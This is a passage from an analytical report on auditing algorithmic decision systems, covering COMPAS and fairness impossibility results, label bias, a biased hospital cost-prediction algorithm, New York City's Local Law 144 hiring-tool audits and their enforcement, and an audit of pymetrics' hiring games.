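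A score can have a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in two groups and still have different false positive rates. If each group has 100 people and 60 people in the first group reoffend, the score flags 36 of them. Since 60% of its flags are correct, it flags 60 people altogether. The other 24 are among the 40 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 24/40, or 60%. If 30 people in the second group reoffend, the score flags 18 of them and 30 people altogether. The other 12 are among the 70 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 12/70, or about 17%.

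Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is three and a half times as likely to be flagged in the first group. The example also shows a weakness of predictive parity. In the first group, the score flags 60% of the people who reoffend and 60% of those who don't, so it is no better than flagging people at random. Its PPV matches that of the second group only because so many people in the first group reoffend.

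In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and TPR for Black defendants as for white defendants, the identity implies that its false positive rate would have been 38% for Black defendants, compared with 23.5% for white defendants. So most of the gap the reporters found follows from the difference in base rates. The rest is mainly because the software flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

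### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova used the identity to show that when base rates differ, an imperfect score with equal PPV in both groups cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cutoff. Their three conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that the average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups, and that the average score of people who do not reoffend is also the same in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. It can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

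The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the score, so it applies to a judge's hunches as much as to software. Replacing COMPAS with human judgement would not remove the conflict.

The theorems do not fix the size of the gap, and better prediction can shrink it a great deal. With a PPV and a TPR of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the false positive rates in the worked example would be 15% and about 4%, a difference of 11 percentage points instead of 43. COMPAS did not predict very well. Its higher-risk labels were right 61% of the time. *How to (partially) evaluate automated decision systems* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2018) describes a later experiment by Dressel and Farid, in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, as did a simple formula with two inputs. Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that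 the experiment wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of those questionnaire items play no part in the risk score, but this correction doesn't make the model more accurate.

The theorems also don't determine which condition to give up. Chouldechova considered three ways to adjust a score. The first keeps PPV equal and equalises false positive rates, but in Broward County this would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. The second does the same for false negative rates, which leaves false positive rates unequal. The third allows PPV to differ and equalises both error rates, for example by setting a different cutoff for each race. Chouldechova thought this might be the best choice in some cases. But two defendants with the same score could then get different labels because of their race, which many people would say an audit should prevent.

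Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend a resolution, and there are reasonable arguments on each side. False positive rates depend on who is in the data. If police began to book many people with almost no chance of reoffending, the false positive rate would fall, even though no one already in the data would have a different score. The rate is therefore an unreliable guide to how the software treats an individual. Calibration can be just as misleading. A score that assigned everyone in a group the group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but would ignore everything else about the person.

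How a court uses a score should probably matter most. Suppose a higher-risk label adds 30 days in jail. Chouldechova calculates the average difference in penalty among people who do not reoffend by multiplying the extra penalty by the gap in false positive rates. Here that is 30 × 0.213, or about six more days for Black defendants. If the label instead led to help with housing or drug treatment, the same gap would be much less troubling. An auditor can measure the gap from scores and arrest records alone, but to judge how serious it is, the auditor also needs to know what the court does with the label.

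### Arrests are not crimes

The argument so far equates rearrest with reoffending. COMPAS predicts arrests, and ProPublica and Northpointe both checked it against arrests, but courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people in the table's "not rearrested" rows must have committed crimes without getting caught.

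This would matter less if police caught offenders from every group at the same rate. Suppose instead that half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police catch 80% of the offenders in the first group and 60% in the second. Arrest records will show reoffending rates of 40% and 30%, though the true rate is 50% in both. If a score is calibrated to arrests, people with a score of 30% have the same chance of arrest in either group, but their chance of committing a new crime is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, in the first group and 0.3/0.6, or 50%, in the second. The score would overstate the danger from the first group relative to the second, and comparing scores with arrest records could not reveal the error.

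Some evidence suggests that patterns of arrests do differ from patterns of crime in this way. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe a study in Oakland, California, in which Lum and Isaac compared drug arrests with an estimate of where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. When the researchers ran a published predictive policing algorithm on the police records, they found it would have sent officers mainly to two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations.

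Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call this problem label bias, where the label is the outcome a model learns to predict. They show that giving such a model more information can make it worse. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly predict that this person is more likely to be arrested again, but a court that reads the prediction as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that this person is also more likely to reoffend.

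The Broward County data can't show how far this affects COMPAS, because no record exists of the crimes that police missed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offending for the same reason. In medicine, researchers have compared the proxy with a measure much closer to the outcome that matters.

### A hospital score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used product at a large academic hospital. One of the researchers, Sendhil Mullainathan, had also worked on the résumé experiment in Chicago and Boston and on the impossibility proof. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*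 noted that the study did not name the product or its developer.

The researchers had far more information than ProPublica's reporters. For 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, they had the insurance claims the algorithm used and the scores it produced. They also knew what the developer had designed it to predict. Separately, they had the patients' medical records, including diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, and the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

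The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme. At that level, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, so the gap was not caused by how doctors record diagnoses. If the score is treated as a measure of need, it understated the needs of Black patients relative to those of white patients.

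The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of a patient's care in the next year, and its scores were well calibrated to cost and about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Cost was a poor proxy for need when comparing Black and white patients. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors treat them differently. More of the spending on Black patients also went to emergency visits and dialysis, and less to planned surgery and specialists. An accurate prediction of cost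 will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

### What changed when the target changed

The researchers measured the effect on the programme by simulating swaps at the 97th percentile. If a Black patient just below that cutoff was sicker than a white patient just above it, the two changed places. The researchers repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

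The 46.5% figure is better read as a measure of how large the gap was than as a forecast of what a corrected algorithm would do. People often quote it as the result of replacing cost with a better target, but the simulation did not retrain anything. It relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance, and it never replaced a healthier Black patient with a sicker white one.

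In a second experiment, which comes closer to a forecast, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same kind of data, without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the top 3% of patients each algorithm chose.

| Target | Black share of those chosen | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
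| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. It also captured more of the illness but less of the spending. A hospital that mainly wants to save money may or may not accept that trade, although these programmes are arguably meant to reduce the avoidable costs in the second row.

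Doctors corrected little of the bias. They reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for enrollment, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each score level, at the same rates, would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level would have made it 26.9%. Like police officers who check face matches, the doctors did not reliably catch the software's mistakes.

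The researchers contacted the developer only after they had finished. The developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found the same pattern, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients at the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the software unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

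### Why queries would have missed it

An outside auditor who could send this algorithm any number of invented patients would still have found no bias with a paired test. Race was not an input, so two patients who differed only in race would have received the same score.

Comparing selection rates among real patients would have misled an auditor. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. The impact ratio for white patients is 0.63, well under the four-fifths threshold, so an auditor applying that rule would have concluded that the algorithm might be biased against white patients. The rule is based on the premise that equal rates are fair, but the Black patients in this hospital were considerably sicker, and an algorithm that chose by need would have selected even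 more of them.

An auditor might still have found a clue by querying the model with two invented patients who had the same diagnoses but different past spending. Their scores would probably have differed, which would suggest that the algorithm was tracking spending. But this alone would not have revealed the racial bias, which arises because Black patients receive less care for the same illnesses. No query to the model could uncover that disparity, so finding it required medical records linked to the scores.

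Even a fuller technical review could have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the model, because cost is reliable, well measured and closely related to use of care. On this view, an ethical review that starts after a model has been trained and validated is too late, because the important decision, what the model should predict, has already been made.

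### Should auditors question the objective?

Massimo Ragnedda and Maria Laura Ruiu, who study digital inequality, draw a broader conclusion from the hospital case in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026). They argue that an audit which accepts a system's objective can certify an unjust policy. They call this "bias laundering". Someone makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and it reaches the public with an auditor's approval. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

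Ragnedda and Ruiu's power test would add four questions to an audit. Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider? Who controls the data, the model and the contracts? Who benefits, and who bears the burden of errors, including the time spent on appeals? Who can contest a decision and have it corrected? Ragnedda and Ruiu want regulators to build these questions into existing impact assessments and procurement reviews for systems that affect areas such as work, welfare and policing, so the test would not need a new agency. Where trade secrets or security are at stake, part of the answer could go into a confidential annex.

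They anticipate the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others. They answer that the objective is already a policy choice. In their view, an audit should make that choice visible and record who is responsible for it, while legislators, courts and affected communities decide whether it is right.

That answer is reasonable, but it leaves practical difficulties. An auditor who rejects the stated objective has no agreed standard to put in its place. Obermeyer and colleagues call the hospital algorithm's choice of cost as its target reasonable, since the programme partly aimed to save money, and the ten most widely used algorithms of this type were commonly judged by how well they predicted cost. A different auditor could have approved the same target. A hired auditor would also find it hard to tell a client that its objective is wrong.

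An auditor can still do the factual part of the job without setting policy. If a hospital states that it wants to help the sickest patients, an auditor can measure whether cost tracks sickness equally well for Black and white patients. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) already includes a check on whether a prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Such checks do not always need a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the hospital cost problem and reports that it could identify the least biased of three targets from 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available.

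Auditors can use methods like this only to choose between recorded outcomes. A hospital can compare cost with blood tests and diagnoses, but a court has no record of undetected crime to compare with arrests. An auditor of COMPAS could report that the score predicts arrest, name who chose that target, and explain how uneven policing might distort it. It is up to legislatures and courts to decide whether judges should detain people based on such a forecast.

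## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools

Researchers, reporters or a government department chose to carry out the audits described so far. New York City requires employers who use certain hiring software to obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

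The law only requires employers to measure and disclose bias, and sets no pass mark. An employer could publish an audit showing that its software selects Black women at half the rate of white men, and keep using it. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination would still apply.

### Which tools and employers the law covers

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. The law excludes spreadsheets and junk email filters. It covers screening, so it can apply to a tool that only sorts applications for interview, even if people make the final choice.

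The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, remote jobs attached to one, and employment agencies located in the city. The law protects only people who have already applied for a specific position, so it does not cover tools that search a bank of résumés or invite people to apply. Audits under the law therefore will not show which groups those tools never invited.

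The most important limit on the law's scope comes from the words "substantially assist", which DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as by a recruiter. The law firm Proskauer concludes that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the only or most significant factor in the decision.

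Suppose an employer choosing whom to interview gives a software score 40% of the weight, work experience 35% and a writing test 25%. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other criterion. If the employer changes the weights to 40, 40 and 20, the score still counts for 40%, but the law probably doesn't apply because work experience now counts for just as much.

Employers make this judgement themselves and don't have to report it to anyone. Wright and colleagues point out that two companies can use identical software and have different legal duties because they describe their internal processes differently. Applicants cannot see the weights, and recruiters who read a score next to a résumé may not know how much it influences them. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and others showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition.

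### What the auditor calculates

An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, has no employment relationship with the employer or vendor during the audit, and has no direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. Either the employer or the vendor can commission the audit, and in both cases it is a second-party audit. A vendor that commissions an audit of its own product can pass the report to customers, but the employer is responsible if nobody has done an audit.

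For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of the two, for a total of up to 23 ratios. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate.

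Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the passing score. The auditor of such a tool finds the median score of all applicants and each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. The auditor then calculates the impact ratio from scoring rates instead of selection rates. In an example in the city's rule, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median for "culture fit", so the ratio for women is 44.7/54.3, or 0.82.

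A scoring rate can differ greatly from what happens to applicants, because few employers with hundreds of applicants interview the top half. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the selection rates are 16% and 4% and the actual ratio is 0.25. Holistic AI, a company that performs these audits, also warned in a public comment posted on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that the metric could be misleading when scores fall into two clusters.

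The required calculations cover only race, ethnicity and sex. A tool could reject almost everyone over 50, or everyone who needs extra time on a test because of a disability, and still produce perfect ratios. Auditors may examine other groups, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly all auditors examined only the required ones.

### What employers publish and what applicants learn

Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the employment section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose race or sex the auditor did not know. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all this online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

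Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice lists the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess, and explains how to request another selection process or a reasonable accommodation, if one is available. The city's rule explicitly does not require employers to provide another process, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the provision when it describes it as a right to opt out.

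A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500 each. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and so does a failure to give notice. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but they note that the law's text does not make clear whether violations add up by system, by applicant or by job posting.

### Few employers have published audits

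Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures don't prove that any employer broke the law, though they look like widespread noncompliance. An employer without a report may use no hiring software, or may use it in a way that falls outside the law's definition. It may have posted an audit somewhere the students didn't look, or sent its notices by email. It may also be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a problem the researchers call "null compliance", so the researchers could not count the employers that failed to comply.

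An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it, because the fine for not publishing is small compared with the possible cost of a discrimination lawsuit, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the person suing. Nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. Ratios that high may be typical of hiring software, or employers may have published mainly when the results were good. It is impossible to tell which from the published audits, because they are not a random sample of the tools in use.

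### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues continued the search until early November 2024, spending hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, where an audit means the results for one tool and one type of position. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost unless somebody had saved them. The law requires an audit every year, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

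At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the students' finding because each audit can report 23 ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across half the audits. Some of the low ratios will be due to chance in small groups. They appeared only when auditors separated applicants by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was below four-fifths of a white group's rate. The other cases showed no clear pattern.

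Auditors applied the definition inconsistently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible to be the comparison group.

The data were often a bigger problem than the calculations. The rule requires historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants, and three-quarters of the reports used them. But an employer may use records pooled from many companies, even if those companies were hiring for different kinds of jobs. The employer must include its own records if it has any, but there is no minimum share. Since each employer sets its own cutoff, the pooled result may not reflect hiring at any of the companies. Readers of a company's audit usually could not tell how much of the data came from that company.

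If too few historical records exist for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city set no requirements for test data and did not define statistical significance. Test data appeared in 16% of the reports, and the researchers could not tell what kind of data the auditor had used in another 9%. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which makes scores roughly equal across groups regardless of how the tool scores real applicants. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for all groups.

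Some companies nevertheless advertised their audits as proof of fairness. One audit based entirely on test data had a dashboard that showed every result in green. A vendor wrote that its audit ensured that no bias influenced its screening features, but the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on any point.

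### How missing race data can move a ratio across 0.8

Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of the people assessed. Several lacked it for more than half. The auditor must report the number of people with missing data but excludes them from the calculations. City guidance forbids auditors to fill in missing data by inferring race or sex, for instance with software that guesses from names. Such guesses would introduce their own errors.

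The sample audit in the city's rule shows how much missing demographic data can matter. The tool selected 215 of 412 white men (52.2%), the highest rate of any group, and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%). The impact ratio for Black men, which is their selection rate divided by that of white men, is 0.806, just above the four-fifths threshold. According to a note, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown race or sex. The table shows how the ratio changes under different assumptions about those 250 people, if the rate for white men stays the same.

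| Black men among the 250 | Black men selected | Black men assessed | Selection rate | Impact ratio for Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 226 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| 2, neither selected | 95 | 228 | 41.7% | 0.798 |
| 22, of whom 9 selected | 104 | 248 | 41.9% | 0.804 |
| 22, of whom 8 selected | 103 | 248 | 41.5% | 0.796 |
| 250, none selected | 95 | 476 | 20.0% | 0.38 |
| 250, all selected | 345 | 476 | 72.5% | 1.00 |

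Two rejected Black men who left the form blank would be enough to move the tool's result across the threshold. The rows with 22 are the most realistic, since Black men make up 8.8% of the applicants whose race and sex are known, and 8.8% of 250 is 22. In those rows, the result depends on whether the tool selected eight or nine of them. In the last row, Black men become the most selected group, and the ratio for white men falls to 0.72.

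Gerchick and colleagues calculated the extremes for every audit that gave enough information. If x people are missing, a group's true selection rate must lie between

selected/(assessed + x) and (selected + x)/(assessed + x).

They divided these bounds by the highest group's published rate. On the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone missing belonged to the same group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is very unlikely to be true. When they assumed instead that the missing people resembled the known applicants in race and sex, the figure fell to 28%.

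The sample audit has one ratio below 0.8, which is 0.789 for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The group makes up less than 1% of the applicants, so the auditor could have left this ratio out. Auditors frequently omitted the ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Omitting them is statistically defensible because ratios for such small groups mean little, but it also means that these applicants can go unexamined every year.

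### Enforcement that waited for complaints

The DCWP learns of most possible violations from complaints, and it has received few. Under its guidance, a complaint should include the name and type of the tool. Failure to give notice is one of the violations an applicant might want to report, but an applicant who received no notice would not normally know the tool's name or type.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". State auditors had placed test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller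 was advised to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and had conducted the audits behind a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The comparison is good evidence that the department's checks missed problems. It doesn't show how many employers had ignored the law altogether, because the companies came from lists compiled by Cornell University researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had published something.

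The state auditors blamed the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook and to consult the city's technology office when deciding whether something was a violation. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, had given the City Council a different explanation six months earlier. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, said that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous city administration had provided no new resources for the task. She described the department's approach as "education-first".

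The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it had received so few complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify how people can complain, keep better records, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the state had identified. Wright and colleagues had interpreted the law as giving the department no power to act proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations on its own initiative and rarely did.

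The 2023 rule was still in force in July 2026, according to the city's rules website. In August, the department's page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, had no new rule or enforcement announcement and still included the statement that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect the city's own employees but does not amend the audit law.

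Samuel Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner at the start of the year. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine has stressed enforcing existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy. So far his most visible work has concerned prices, subscriptions and employment agencies. In February the department sent notices to more than 270 businesses in a campaign for job seekers, but the campaign was aimed at predatory agencies (DCWP, 2026). The department now seems better equipped to enforce Local Law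 144, but there is little sign yet that it has made this a priority.

### The case for a first step, and employers' objections

Before the law, the public had almost no information on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Defenders of the law can fairly say that even incomplete audits let outsiders check the numbers, which is how researchers discovered the random test data and the missing applicants. The law also created a market for auditors and a place to try out auditing methods. In *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), New York City's elected Public Advocate describes the law as a first-in-the-nation attempt to combat hiring discrimination without comprehensive national legislation.

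Several of the law's faults would be easy to correct. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and in a standard format. They also recommend that employers keep old audits online and identify the version of the tool each audit covers. Broadening the definition of covered tools would probably matter more, because the agency can publish only the audits that employers think they have to conduct.

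Employers objected to the delay. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, and that waiting ten business days before screening applicants would prolong staff shortages. The city's guidance largely resolves this objection by allowing an employer to post one general notice on its website, wait ten business days, and then use the tool for every later vacancy without waiting again.

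Another objection is that the law requires audits of software but not of the people it replaces. One public commenter argued that a recruiter who rejects a CV after ten seconds leaves no record of the reason, whereas a test score can be checked. The résumé experiments described earlier support this concern about human decisions, since they found discrimination by employers. But software used by many employers can repeat the same error across all of them, which is a reason to examine it first. The objection is stronger as a complaint about what applicants learn, because someone who sees a poor ratio and asks for human review has no comparable figures for the human reviewers.

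The fairest complaint is that an employer who audits honestly and publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while one who decides that its tool is exempt publishes nothing. Federal authorities have offered no safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for companies that follow the rules. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that takes a different approach, with hiring provisions that take effect in October 2027. It requires notices instead of audits, but allows courts and the state's human rights commission to consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, although they may be the only ones who see the results.

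### Adverse impact after the federal retreat

A low impact ratio has legal consequences only if some other law prohibits adverse impact. The main federal law that does so is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A worker bringing such a claim does not have to prove intent to discriminate, but must first show that a particular practice disadvantages a group defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that would do less harm.

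In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing adverse-impact liability. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote adverse impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But they can no longer expect much help from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which used to investigate such claims and sometimes sued employers itself. Losing that help matters a great deal in cases about hiring software, because a single applicant rarely has the data or the money to prove a statistical case.

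The four-fifths rule has a weaker legal basis than the claim it helps to identify. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Title VII lets the EEOC make binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as the EEOC acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory plan, so its part of the guidelines never bound the courts. The commission now plans to rescind that part. National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, without changing how other agencies interpret the guidelines. No final rule had appeared at the time of that report, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins stresses that the commission's agenda states its intent and does not change the law.

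If the guidelines were rescinded, a court could still find adverse impact at a ratio of 0.7. Employers would also lose the guidelines' explanation of how to show that a test with an adverse impact is related to the job.

Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the race and sex of their workers to the federal government. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed, by two votes to one, to abolish that report. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the commission must consider public comments and issue a final rule before the requirement ends. If it ends, New York City may have to amend its law to say which groups an auditor should compare. The impact ratio would not change, because the city's rule contains its own definition.

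State and city law has become more important as a result. The DCWP refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and Local Law 144 does not affect applicants' existing rights to sue. New York has also written adverse impact into its legislation, which Schwartz & Perry, a firm that represents workers, regards as a new way to challenge hiring algorithms. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Illinois does not require an audit, so employers can be liable for discriminatory effects they have not measured.

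## One hiring vendor examined twice

Two groups of researchers have examined the hiring software of pymetrics, a company founded in 2013 that screens job applicants through online games. In 2020 the company paid a university team to check how it tested its models for bias before release, and the team concluded that the company had passed. In 2026 a second group published an analysis of about 4.2 million applications that the models had scored. It found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions it could test.

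### From games to a recommendation

An employer that buys the service sends its applicants to a website or app, where they play 12 or 16 short games that can't be won or lost. The core games come from psychological studies and are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, willingness to take risks and altruism. The software records how each person plays and converts the record into a few dozen numbers, which do not include race or sex.

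*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the company built a model for each job. Between 50 and 100 of the employer's best current employees in that role played the games. The company then chose a comparison group of past players from its database who resembled likely applicants, and trained a model to tell the two groups apart. Applicants who played like the best employees scored high. The software typically recommended applicants who scored above the 50th percentile and highly recommended those above the 70th.

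Imitating current employees can also reproduce an employer's past preferences, so the company tested each model before release. The test used a third set of players, usually more than 10,000 people who had volunteered their race and sex, with each group equally represented. A data scientist compared the groups' pass rates at both cutoffs. If the model failed the four-fifths rule, the software looked for another combination of game measurements that predicted well with a smaller gap. For example, if a measure of reaction time helped a model only slightly but men and women scored very differently on it, leaving it out would narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy. If no version met both standards, the company asked the employer to reconsider which employees to imitate, or abandoned the model.

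In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) wrote that it also checked its models often after release, because the mix of real applicants can change the results.

### What the paid auditors checked

Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, led the first examination in the summer of 2020. His team had to establish whether the company's code worked as the company had promised in its documents. The auditors asked whether the code calculated impact ratios correctly, whether the models used race or sex as inputs, and whether a dishonest client could get a biased model past the test. They also looked for safeguards against staff mistakes and for hidden assumptions in how the company cleaned its data.

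The auditors received the source code, internal manuals and the working files for seven finished models. The company picked five of the seven at random from recent projects and a sixth because the client had requested extensive changes to the bias test. Only one model's files included the data behind it, and the auditors spent most of their time on those files.

The code calculated the ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups, and the models did not use race, sex or obvious proxies such as postcodes. The auditors then acted as a dishonest client and fed in manipulated data about the employees to imitate. Each time, the software either produced no model that passed or removed the bias. A data scientist at the company could have got around the test more easily, because the software let them upload an untested model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist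 of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

Their most technical check concerned missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, the company filled the gap with the median value for all players. Some groups had more gaps than others, and the groups also played differently, so the filled-in values could have hidden a real difference in pass rates. The auditors filled the gaps using several other methods and repeated the bias test, and the model still passed.

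The auditors wrote that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to its limits, which were considerable. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard and not to test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games predict performance at work, a limit that Wilson stressed when HR Brew (2022) interviewed him about the result.

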